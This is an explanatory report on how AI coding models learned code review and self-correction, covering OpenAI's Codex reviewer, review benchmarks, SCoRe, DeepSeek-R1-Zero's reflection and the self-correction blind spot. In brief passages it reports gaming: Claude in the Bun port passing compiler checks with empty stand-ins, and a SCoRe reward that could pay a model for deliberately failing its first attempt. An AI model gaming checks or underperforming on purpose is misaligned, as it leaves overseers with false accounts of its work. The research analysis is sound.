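Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a fuller account of the reviewer in this model and its successor. Their aim was a reviewer that developers would keep switched on, so they accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They want comments that maximise

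P(correct) × C_saved − C_checking − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where each C is a cost. Suppose a comment about the reusable reset link would save 120 minutes of trouble if correct, takes 10 minutes to check, and does 20 minutes' worth of damage if wrong. It is worth posting if the reviewer is more than about 21 per cent sure. A comment about a badly named variable, which might save 5 minutes, isn't worth the 10 minutes of checking even if it is certainly correct.

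OpenAI's human evaluations help separate what GPT-5 could already do from what tools and extra training added. Given only the *diff* (the lines a change adds and removes), GPT-5 made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it search the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Dedicated review training improved the results further. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz says this training greatly increased precision (the share of comments that are correct).

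So GPT-5 could already find serious faults without the Codex training, and much of what it lacked was judgment about which comments to make. However, OpenAI combined the review training with other training on software work. It reports no results for a version with the rest of the Codex training but no review training, so we can't tell whether learning to write code improved the reviewing. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5 itself had been trained to review code.

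OpenAI made review a separate task because checking code during training and reviewing it on a real project have different requirements. The automated checks used to train a model to write code look for as many mistakes as possible. False alarms are acceptable there, and the checks can use extra information about what the task requires. A model reviewing a real project often has to guess what the author intended, and people will ignore it if it is wrong too often. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against using one checker for both jobs.

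### What the deployment figures measure

Codex uses the same model to write code and to review it, so the model could learn to write code whose faults it doesn't catch. To watch for this, OpenAI compares how people respond to reviews of Codex's code and of human code. The reviewer comments on 36 per cent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46 per cent lead the author to change the code, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written pull requests.

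Trębacz and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's code. But a code change doesn't prove the comment was right, and neither percentage counts the faults the reviewer missed. The 7-point difference might mean that the reviewer is worse at judging Codex's work, or only that people treat the two kinds of code differently.

OpenAI also tested how much effort a review needs by varying how many tokens a new reviewer could use to look for problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens Codex had used to write the code, the new reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More tokens mostly reduced false alarms. With fewer tokens, performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The results support the idea that checking code takes less work than writing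 it, at least for faults a model had already found, but they can't show how hard other faults are to find.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and over 80 per cent of the reactions to its comments were positive. These reactions are useful because reviews are hard to grade any other way. Trębacz recalls deciding that a comment on her own code was wrong, then finding after an hour's work that it was right. An engineer grading comments on someone else's code may well make the same mistake and never find out.

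### MiniMax's review tasks

MiniMax also makes review tasks from pull requests. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the model reads a code change and looks for possible defects without running anything, and a second language model checks the result for consistency. MiniMax calls these tasks "approximately verifiable".

This is targeted training, but its signal is weaker than in MiniMax's test-writing tasks, where running the code shows whether a test works. A second language model may overlook the same faults as the first, and might then approve a review that missed them. Planting a bug first, as OpenAI's contractors did, would give the checker a known fault to look for. MiniMax does plant bugs, but describes this as a way to make repair tasks harder.

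The technical report doesn't give the number of review tasks or how well the models reviewed without them, so it can't show how much those tasks contributed. Anthropic found that one of its models was a poor tester before tuning.

### Choosing a proposal

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, contains more than 1,400 tasks taken from paid jobs on Upwork. In some the model writes code, and in the "manager" tasks it reviews several technical proposals and picks the best. The choice counts as correct if it matches that of the manager who commissioned the work. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded at 44.9 per cent of the manager tasks and 26.2 per cent of the coding tasks.

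It is tempting to conclude that the model was better at judging code than at writing it. But a manager task can be passed by luck, which is almost impossible when writing a program. Suppose every task offered four proposals, and the model recognised the right one in a share *k* of cases and guessed in the rest. Then

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.449,

which gives k = 0.265, almost exactly the coding score. The number four is only an illustration, and the two sets contain different jobs, so the match has no significance in itself. It does show that guessing alone could explain the gap.

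Choosing between proposals is also easier than most reviewing in one respect, because their differences draw attention to the decisions that matter, such as whether a reset link should work twice. A reviewer who sees only one change has to think of the alternative unaided.

### Are the best coding models the best reviewers?

If reviewing came mainly from general ability, stronger models should score highest on review benchmarks. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, warn that the datasets differ widely and give little indication of which abilities they test. The 2026 benchmarks do, however, report separate scores for finding faults and for making worthwhile comments, and the two sets of scores follow different patterns.

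*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 pull requests with their human reviewers' comments, and tested eight models on 100 of the pull requests. The table's first column gives the share of the human reviewers' points that each model found when it saw the diff and a short summary. The second gives the share of each model's comments that were factually wrong or referred to code it hadn't seen, averaged over three kinds of prompt.

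| Model | Human reviewers' points found | False comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 19.3% |

Haiku is smaller and cheaper than Sonnet, yet it found about as many of the problems. Sonnet made fewer false comments than Haiku. GPT-4o made the fewest but also found fewer problems.

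Kumar concludes that the models remain far below human experts, but no human took the test, and the estimate of human performance comes from earlier literature. In the first column, a model also gets no credit for finding a real fault that the human reviewers missed.

Kumar's models did worse when the prompt included more of the surrounding code. This seems to contradict OpenAI's experience, but the set-ups were quite different. Kumar pasted selected extracts into a prompt of about 2,500 tokens at most, while OpenAI's reviewer could look up anything and run the code to check suspected problems.

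Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench-v2* from faults already documented in SWE-bench. They traced the lines changed by each repair back to the pull request that had introduced them, and asked models to review that pull request. The best systems found about a third of the faults. This is a better result than it sounds, because the original developers had accepted all 174 changes in the main test, so the faults had got past whatever review the projects had. However, the projects and their repairs are public, and a model may have seen some of them in training.

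GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini both did better than two open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. Pereira and colleagues had expected this from the models' general strength, and they treat it as a sign that the benchmark works. But the two GPT-5 models found nearly the same share of faults once the harness had them criticise and revise their reviews, with 33.7 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 33.0 per cent for GPT-5.2. The share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower for GPT-5-mini.

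That is similar to the difference between Haiku and Sonnet. In both pairs, the stronger model found no more faults but raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI's review training also had its clearest effect on false alarms. Two pairs are a small sample, and a difference in training could explain either result as easily as a difference in general ability. None of these benchmarks controlled for how much practice the models had at reviewing.

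The self-criticism step raised GPT-5-mini's score by 7 to 13 points, depending on which of three language models judged the comments. It raised GPT-5.2's score by only 3 to 6 points, which could be chance. Part of the smaller model's weakness was evidently that it didn't recheck its work unless the harness prompted it to.

Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, made comments that were useful 78.0 per cent of the time, but it found only 8.1 per cent of the known faults. Both measures are necessary because a reviewer can seem good by making sensible suggestions about style while missing important faults.

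Real reviews also take several rounds, and the author changes the code after each one. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests models on this process with 2,269 tasks in five programming languages. Models did worse as the number of rounds increased, missing many faults and raising many false alarms.

### When reviewing turns into rewriting

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 LiveCodeBench problems, then review their own and each other's drafts without running them. The model that wrote better code was also the better reviewer, which at first seems to favour the by-product explanation.

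| Draft written by | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The reviewer in this experiment had to submit a final program and no comments. The scores depend much more on which model reviewed the draft than on which model wrote it. About 90 per cent of the programs passed whenever Claude was the reviewer, and about 84 per cent passed whenever GPT-5.5 was. A reviewer that ignored the draft and solved the problem again could produce much the same pattern, so the scores may measure skill at writing code more than skill at finding faults.

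False alarms can lead a reviewer to break working code if it edits the code itself. When GPT-5.5 revised Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 of the 10 that failed but broke 13 of the 106 that worked. If it had only left comments, someone would have had a chance to reject those changes.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked AI reviewers only to judge whether a coding agent's patch solved the problem. Larger reviewers were not consistently better. When given structured evidence that nobody had checked, reviewers caught more bad patches but also rejected more good ones. Two of the six reviewers judged all 122 new cases correctly when they had official test results and the evidence was in whichever of two formats suited each reviewer. Developers using an agent on new work don't have those official tests. Guo and colleagues tried replacing them with automatic checks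 and generated tests, and most of the false rejections then came from cases these left undecided.

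## Do models correct their own mistakes without being trained to?

A fault has to be detected before it can be corrected. Suppose a password reset link works twice when it should work only once. If a test fails for that reason, the failure shows that something is wrong, and the model only has to repair it. If the harness has no such test and only prompts the model to review its work, the model must first determine whether anything needs repair. Researchers call this second case *intrinsic self-correction*, though it involves reviewing the work as well as correcting it.

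A second attempt can also do harm. If a model gets a share *p* of tasks right the first time, a second attempt changes its success rate by

(1 − p) · f − p · s,

where *f* is the share of its wrong answers that it repairs and *s* is the share of its right answers that it spoils. With a reliable test, *s* is close to zero, because the model stops when the test passes. Without one, a model that is usually right has a lot to lose. With invented values of p = 0.9, f = 0.3 and s = 0.05, it repairs 3 answers in 100 and spoils 4.5.

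### Second thoughts in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their own answer, and then answer again using that review, for up to two rounds. In a separate condition, they compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, which is roughly what a perfect test would do. One of their benchmarks, CommonSenseQA, is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

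| Model and benchmark | First answer | After two unaided rounds | Stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting that self-correction worked had used the correct answers in this way. Scores in the last column can't fall, and on multiple-choice questions they can rise by luck. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with up to two random guesses among the untried options would raise its score to about 88 per cent. The gain on GSM8K, where answers are numbers, is harder to explain by guessing.

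The researchers concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The wording of the prompt also mattered. After one round of review, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5 to 88.0 per cent when the prompt asked it to look for serious problems, but only to 91.0 per cent, a drop of one answer in 200, when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct.

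None of these models had received the long reasoning training that became common later, so the results are a baseline from before that training. They show that GPT-4 had not gained useful self-correction as a by-product of its general ability.

### Why imitating corrections failed

The obvious remedy is to show a model examples of corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried this before training with rewards. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a new one.

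They built two sets of examples from the results. The first contained cases in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. The second paired wrong answers with right answers that the model had written separately. They also made an extended version of each set, adding cases in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The table gives results on 500 problems and includes SCoRe, the method they eventually developed.

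| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, extended | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Joined answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, extended | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Every example in the first set changes the answer, and the model trained on it continued to change right answers to wrong ones. When trained on the extended set of joined answers, the model stopped changing its answers altogether. Kumar and colleagues call this *behavior collapse*, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it.

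Tests of a model during training revealed a second problem. The model got steadily better at correcting mistakes in a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting those in its own. Training had changed the mistakes it made, so they no longer matched the training examples.

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model trains on its own current mistakes, but it didn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them stayed the same. A model can earn the full reward by solving the problem the first time and copying its answer, so the reward doesn't favour learning to correct mistakes. Moonshot had a similar problem when its orchestrator defaulted to doing all the work itself.

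### Paying for improvement

SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a penalty holds its first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The training maximises the average of

r(second attempt) − β · D(first attempt),

where *D* measures how far the model's probabilities for first attempts have moved from the original ones. Since the model can't improve its first answer much, it can only earn more by making the second one different and better.

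The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, for illustration, repairing a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2 and spoiling a right one costs 2. Repeating the same answer earns no bonus either way.

This sum could reward a model for deliberately getting its first answer wrong. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. The results show little sign that this happened. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6 to 60.0 per cent in mathematics. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, it fell from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, a difference of two problems.

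SCoRe turned an 11.2-point drop in mathematics accuracy between the first and second attempts into a 4.4-point gain. Of this 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from the model changing far fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from it correcting more wrong answers.

On code, the pattern was the reverse. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on the short exercises in MBPP and tested it on the 164 problems in HumanEval, without showing it the tests. A second attempt raised the model's score by 3.0 points before training and by 12.2 points after training (from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent). The trained model repaired 25 programs on its second attempt, up from 13, and spoiled 5, down from 8. So targeted training can improve repair itself, at least on short programs.

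A model can get better at repairing another model's code and still make its own code worse when revising it. Training on joined answers raised the share of PaLM 2's faulty programs that Gemini fixed from 47.3 to 59.8 per cent, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6. Yet when the same trained model revised its own HumanEval programs, its score fell by 1.8 points.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, which is their closest test of whether correction is a by-product of better reasoning. Its accuracy in mathematics was 61.8 per cent on the first attempt and fell to 59.4 per cent after it revised its answers. The original model lost 11.2 points, so practice at solving problems may have made revision less harmful. But the trained model may simply have changed fewer answers, and the researchers don't say how many it repaired and spoiled.

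Removing either SCoRe's first stage or the bonus in its second stage cut the gain on second attempts by about half, to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. SCoRe trained only one round of revision, whereas a coding agent may go through dozens.

### Separate steps for solving and verifying

In SCoRe, the model revises its answer when prompted. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, trained models to decide for themselves when to revise. The model follows each "solve" step with a "verify" step, in which it judges its answer "correct" or "incorrect". It stops if it judges the answer correct and tries again otherwise. Correction therefore depends on accurate judgments, because the model makes an unnecessary attempt if it rejects a correct answer and stops with a wrong one if it misses an error.

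In the first stage, the model learns by imitation. Ma and colleagues sampled wrong solutions from the model itself, followed each one with a verification that recognises the mistake, and ended the sequence with a correct solution. Harder problems got longer sequences, with up to four attempts. They trained the model to reproduce all the verifications and the final solution, but not the wrong solutions.

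Existing models mostly checked an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the two answers, which can repeat the original mistake. Ma and colleagues therefore prompted models to check an answer without re-solving the problem, and used another model to filter out invalid checks.

The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, in one of two forms. The outcome version gives a reward of 1 if the last solution is right and −1 otherwise. The step version scores every solution this way and also scores every verification by whether its verdict was true. It therefore rewards judging directly, while the outcome version leaves the model free to find its own route to a right answer. The researchers found that step rewards made the intermediate steps more accurate, which may help weaker models, and that outcome rewards brought consistent gains to more capable ones.

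With 3,111 starting examples, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 51.0 to 81.6 per cent on MATH500. Correction cannot be credited with all 30 points, because the same model reached 80.2 per cent, only seven problems fewer, by imitating a similar amount of ordinary long reasoning from a stronger model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised this model's score from 50.6 to 69.0 per cent without any training, by leaving out the standard text that surrounds each question. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward took it to 80.0 per cent, without anyone teaching the model to verify or correct.

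### Rechecking under an outcome reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example supporting the view that models learn to correct their mistakes without being trained to. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, directly with reinforcement learning, without first giving it examples of good reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, all the rewards came from fixed rules. The model was rewarded for accuracy, which a program checked by matching the answer or running the code, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. In the prompt, DeepSeek told the model to think before answering but didn't mention checking its work.

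*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the finished models, recounts DeepSeek's report that R1-Zero's answers became longer and more often right as training went on. DeepSeek also reported that the model at some point began to reconsider what it had already written, with phrases such as "wait", and called this an "aha moment". Neither reward was given for reconsidering, so the growth of this behavior fits the definition of a by-product.

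DeepSeek's next model, R1, is a less clear example. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and applied reinforcement learning afterwards. If R1 rechecks its work, it could have copied the habit from those examples.

R1-Zero's result can be reconciled with SCoRe, in which an outcome reward failed to teach correction, because the two set-ups differ in what counts as an attempt. In SCoRe, the model had to give a complete answer and then another, so repeating the first was a safe choice. R1-Zero could correct a mistake while it was still reasoning, before it gave an answer. A model that does this earns the reward more often, and it has no equally good shortcut on problems it can't reliably solve in one pass.

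### Was rechecking already in the base model?

A habit that grows during reinforcement learning may already have been present in the base model. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, on 500 mathematics questions to see whether it reconsidered its answers before any reinforcement learning. They also tested several other base models, taking eight responses to each question at each of ten randomness settings.

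The researchers counted reflection in two ways. A program searched for expressions such as "recheck", "think again" and "go over the steps". The list left out "wait", which models often write without reconsidering anything. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the responses for reflection, including kinds that use none of these words. Both methods made mistakes, so the researchers cross-checked the results.

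Nearly all the base models sometimes reflected, and DeepSeek-V3-Base did so fairly often. This is stronger evidence than the same result for the Qwen models, which may have seen question-and-answer pairs during pre-training and so be less like pure base models. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training with an outcome reward strengthened a habit that began in pre-training.

Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection led to more correct answers. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than responses without it. Reflection may still have helped, because R1-Zero may reconsider mainly when an attempt is already going badly, in which case equal accuracy would suggest a benefit. It also solved most of these questions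 anyway, so there was often little room for improvement. The researchers add that reflection could help during training, by leading the model to try other approaches, without helping afterwards.

They were also sceptical about the growing length of R1-Zero's answers, which many people had taken as a sign of more careful thought. GRPO, the training method, divides each answer's effect by its length, so every token receives a push proportional to

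(reward − average reward) / number of tokens.

Training penalises each token of a wrong 8,000-token answer half as much as each token of a wrong 4,000-token answer, so it discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. This bias can't fully explain why answers grew longer. Among right answers it favours short ones, yet R1-Zero's right answers also grew, from an average of 621 characters to 4,965.

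*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, studied an even earlier stage of training. It tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model in three sizes, on mathematics, logic, general knowledge and predicting what short programs do. Each checkpoint received a question, a flawed line of reasoning and the word "Wait", and had to continue from there. The researchers either planted the flaw themselves or used the model's own failed attempt.

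A second language model looked for *explicit* reflection, meaning words that point out a mistake. When it reported explicit reflection, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, but it missed at least a quarter of the cases. The researchers counted any correct answer in which it found none as *implicit* reflection. That is a loose standard, because a model can also reach the correct answer by ignoring the flawed reasoning or by luck.

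By that standard, 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and task showed reflection when the errors were planted, and 154 did when the errors were the model's own. The standard is easy to meet, since it requires only one instance among hundreds or thousands of questions, so the trends are more informative. The table shows how closely two measures followed the amount of pre-training on three of the tasks, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none.

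| Task | Planted error: points it out | Planted error: right answer | Own error: points it out | Own error: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Program inputs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Program outputs | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

With more pre-training, models became better at both detecting and correcting planted errors. For their own mathematical errors, only detection clearly improved. This is partly because the test used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong, so a model could detect an error and still be unable to solve the problem. On program inputs, models could point out errors at earlier checkpoints than they could fix them.

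This study also gives the clearest evidence that explicit reflection can help. The researchers compared three endings for the flawed reasoning: nothing at all, "Wait", and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with the plain "Wait" came out as a mixture,

accuracy = e · B + (1 − e) · A,

where *e* is how often the model pointed out an error, *B* its accuracy when told that there was one, and *A* its accuracy without any added words when it said nothing about an error. With invented values of A = 0.2 and B = 0.6, a model that points out an error 40 per cent of the time would score 0.36. Further training that raised this to 90 per cent would lift the score to 0.56, though the model had become no better at repairs. R1-Zero's improvement could be partly of this kind.

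The amount of reflection in the training examples also matters. *First Try Matters* (2025) cut worked solutions at different points, from after the first reflection to after the sixth, and completed them so that they still read naturally. Models trained on versions with more reflection were more accurate, even though every version had the same total number of tokens. Those trained on the most reflection wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection than those trained on the least. The higher accuracy doesn't prove that the models' extra reflections corrected mistakes, because the training could also have improved their first answers.

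### Errors that models repair only when they seem to be someone else's

Even if base models can recheck their work, the chat models of 2023 were bad at it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether they lacked the ability or failed to use it. It placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. When its reply already gave "3" as the answer to 1 + 1, a model would often stop there without correcting the error, but it would correct a user who had written the same thing.

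Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | same error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80 per cent of the errors in a user's message but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 per cent, because its recovery rate is 65 per cent lower. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. The errors ranged from trivial slips to real mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that allow this kind of test, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

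These figures don't estimate how many mistakes models leave uncorrected in normal use, because Tsui inserted the errors. When their own uncorrected mistakes were presented as a user's, models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. In the other cases, the model may not have known the right answer. Tsui also acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of position. An error in a user's message invites a fresh reply, while an error in the model's own reply comes where that reply might end.

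The simplest intervention, adding "Wait" after the error, removed 89.3 per cent of the blind spot on average without any training. Qwen3-32B has a "thinking" mode that the user can switch off. With the same weights throughout, it recovered from 4.5 per cent of the errors with thinking off, 79.3 per cent with thinking off but "Wait" added, and 89.4 per cent with thinking on.

Tsui attributes the lack of self-correction to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely contain a mistake followed by its correction. He counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in eight collections of training examples. The typical example had none in five ordinary collections, but in two collections written by reasoning models it had 30 in one and 170 in the other.

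Tsui tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0 per cent on average, and from 97 to 35 per cent on one set of mathematical problems. More than 98 per cent of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit. Reasoning examples differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as working through the options in turn, but Tsui attributes a large share of the effect to the corrections.

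Together with the base-model studies, this suggests that pre-training gave models some ability to recheck their work, fine-tuning on polished answers discouraged them from using it, and reinforcement learning or examples of long reasoning led them to use it again. No experiment has followed one model through all of these steps, and Tsui's tests cover mathematics, logic and simple facts, but not programming.

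Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory instead. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and multiply together the changes that each new token makes to it. The *spectral radius* ρ of the result measures whether repeating this process would make disturbances grow or die away. The theory predicts a blind spot when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" should then restore correction if its effect on the internal state, relative to the size of that state, exceeds

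(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The formula fails when ρ is 1 or more, which is where it is needed. The threshold is then zero or negative, so any word would pass it, and the paper itself calls it vacuous. Petrova and Vejsiu use ρ = 0.95 to explain the effect of "Wait", but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value. They also report an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent before any intervention, the same as Tsui's, but the values they list for their own four language models average about 36 per cent. Tsui's explanation, which attributes the blind spot to training data, has better support.

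### What a failing test adds

When a model's code fails a programmer's tests, the harness returns an error message to the model, much as a user might reply with a complaint. The model therefore doesn't have to interrupt its own reply to notice the mistake. Tsui points out that passing the work to a second instance with a fresh context has a similar effect. The Bun port used separate reviewers in this way.

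The test also determines when the model stops revising. Before SCoRe training, Gemini repaired 4.6 per cent of the mathematics problems on its second attempt and spoiled 15.8 per cent. If a perfect check had kept it from changing its right answers, it would have gained 4.6 points instead of losing 11.2. With the same check, the SCoRe-trained model would have gained 5.8. A good test therefore provides most of what targeted training added in mathematics, without that training.

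Models could correct code using test results before they could review code well, because the tests exposed the errors. In 2023, MetaGPT already improved its programs by running tests and reading the errors, whereas models had missed errors when they only read the code over. Intrinsic self-correction, which uses no outside feedback, depends on the same judgement as review. It was just as unreliable until developers trained models to reason at length or to correct themselves.

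Feedback alone was never enough, however. Kumar and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which strong models couldn't repair their programs when given test cases without the expected results. In 2024, SWE-agent's model also had trouble recovering from a failed edit, even when it was shown the error message. A model still has to work out the cause from the message and choose a different repair.

Current coding models get a great deal of practice at correcting mistakes. MiniMax rewards changes that fix the bug without breaking anything else, which trains correction directly even though the reward depends only on the outcome. During a long attempt, the model may also break something itself, see a test fail and recover before the end. The reward covers that recovery too, without anyone providing examples of it.

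The Bun port of 2026 shows how much a model can correct with feedback, but Sumner organised the repairs, so it doesn't measure how well Claude recovers on its own. The compiler's feedback also covered only part of the task, so Claude could pass its checks with empty stand-ins that fixed nothing.

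## Do general reasoning gains carry over to software work?

If better reasoning explains how models acquired the four skills, two things must be true. Practice on reasoning problems has to improve something the skills depend on, such as planning or checking, and that improvement has to carry over to software work. There is a good deal of evidence about what such practice improves, mostly from small models working on puzzles and mathematics, but much less evidence that the gains carry over to software.

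### Two small models and a number puzzle

In the game Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on this game. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama only about 30.

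To find out why, the researchers had another language model count four habits in the two models' reasoning. *Verification* means checking a result along the way, and *backtracking* means dropping an approach that has failed. *Subgoal setting* means breaking the problem into smaller steps. *Backward chaining* means working back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides 75. On a small scale, the first three resemble review, correction and decomposition, respectively.

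Before any training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over twenty times as many parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

To give Llama the missing habits, Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits, then restarted the reinforcement learning. After examples that included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen had. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30 to 35 per cent, so the extra length wasn't what helped. Most surprisingly, examples that all ended in a wrong answer worked just as well as correct ones, which means that Llama was learning how to approach the puzzle rather than how to solve particular cases.

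In a further experiment, the researchers intervened at a stage closer to pre-training. They sorted documents from a large collection of mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four habits, and had a model rewrite each one as a question, some thoughts and an answer. They then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other before it played Countdown. Llama matched Qwen after training on the documents with the habits, but improved little after training on the others. The habits are rare in ordinary text, even mathematical text, so a base model may not have picked them up.

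These results suggest that checking is only partly a by-product of better reasoning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a habit that already appears in some successful attempts. Qwen began checking its work more often when it was rewarded for right answers, and in that sense the habit emerged without being directly trained. Llama received the same reward but hardly developed the habit, because its base model rarely checked its work. Developers can therefore get checking to emerge by choosing the text a model is trained on before reinforcement learning.

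Decomposition fared worse than checking. When Llama had learned all four habits from examples, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward strengthened verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Each of the two declining habits survived if the examples had paired it only with backtracking. Moonshot's orchestrator and Decugis and colleagues' outline-writing model also tended to stop explicitly dividing their tasks when only the outcome was rewarded.

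The case is weak, though, because planning may not help much in a puzzle with only a handful of numbers. The count also depends on what the model writes down, and late in training Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one sum after another until it reached the target. A model could likewise stop writing down its subgoals while still using them. Gandhi and colleagues leave open which habits would matter in coding.

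### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Gandhi's experiment suggests that reinforcement learning builds on abilities a model already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that current methods add no new ones. They tested models on mathematics, programming and image-based problems before and after training with outcome rewards. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

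The trained models did better with one attempt, but when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained models caught up and then overtook them. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the share it solved.

| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
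|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

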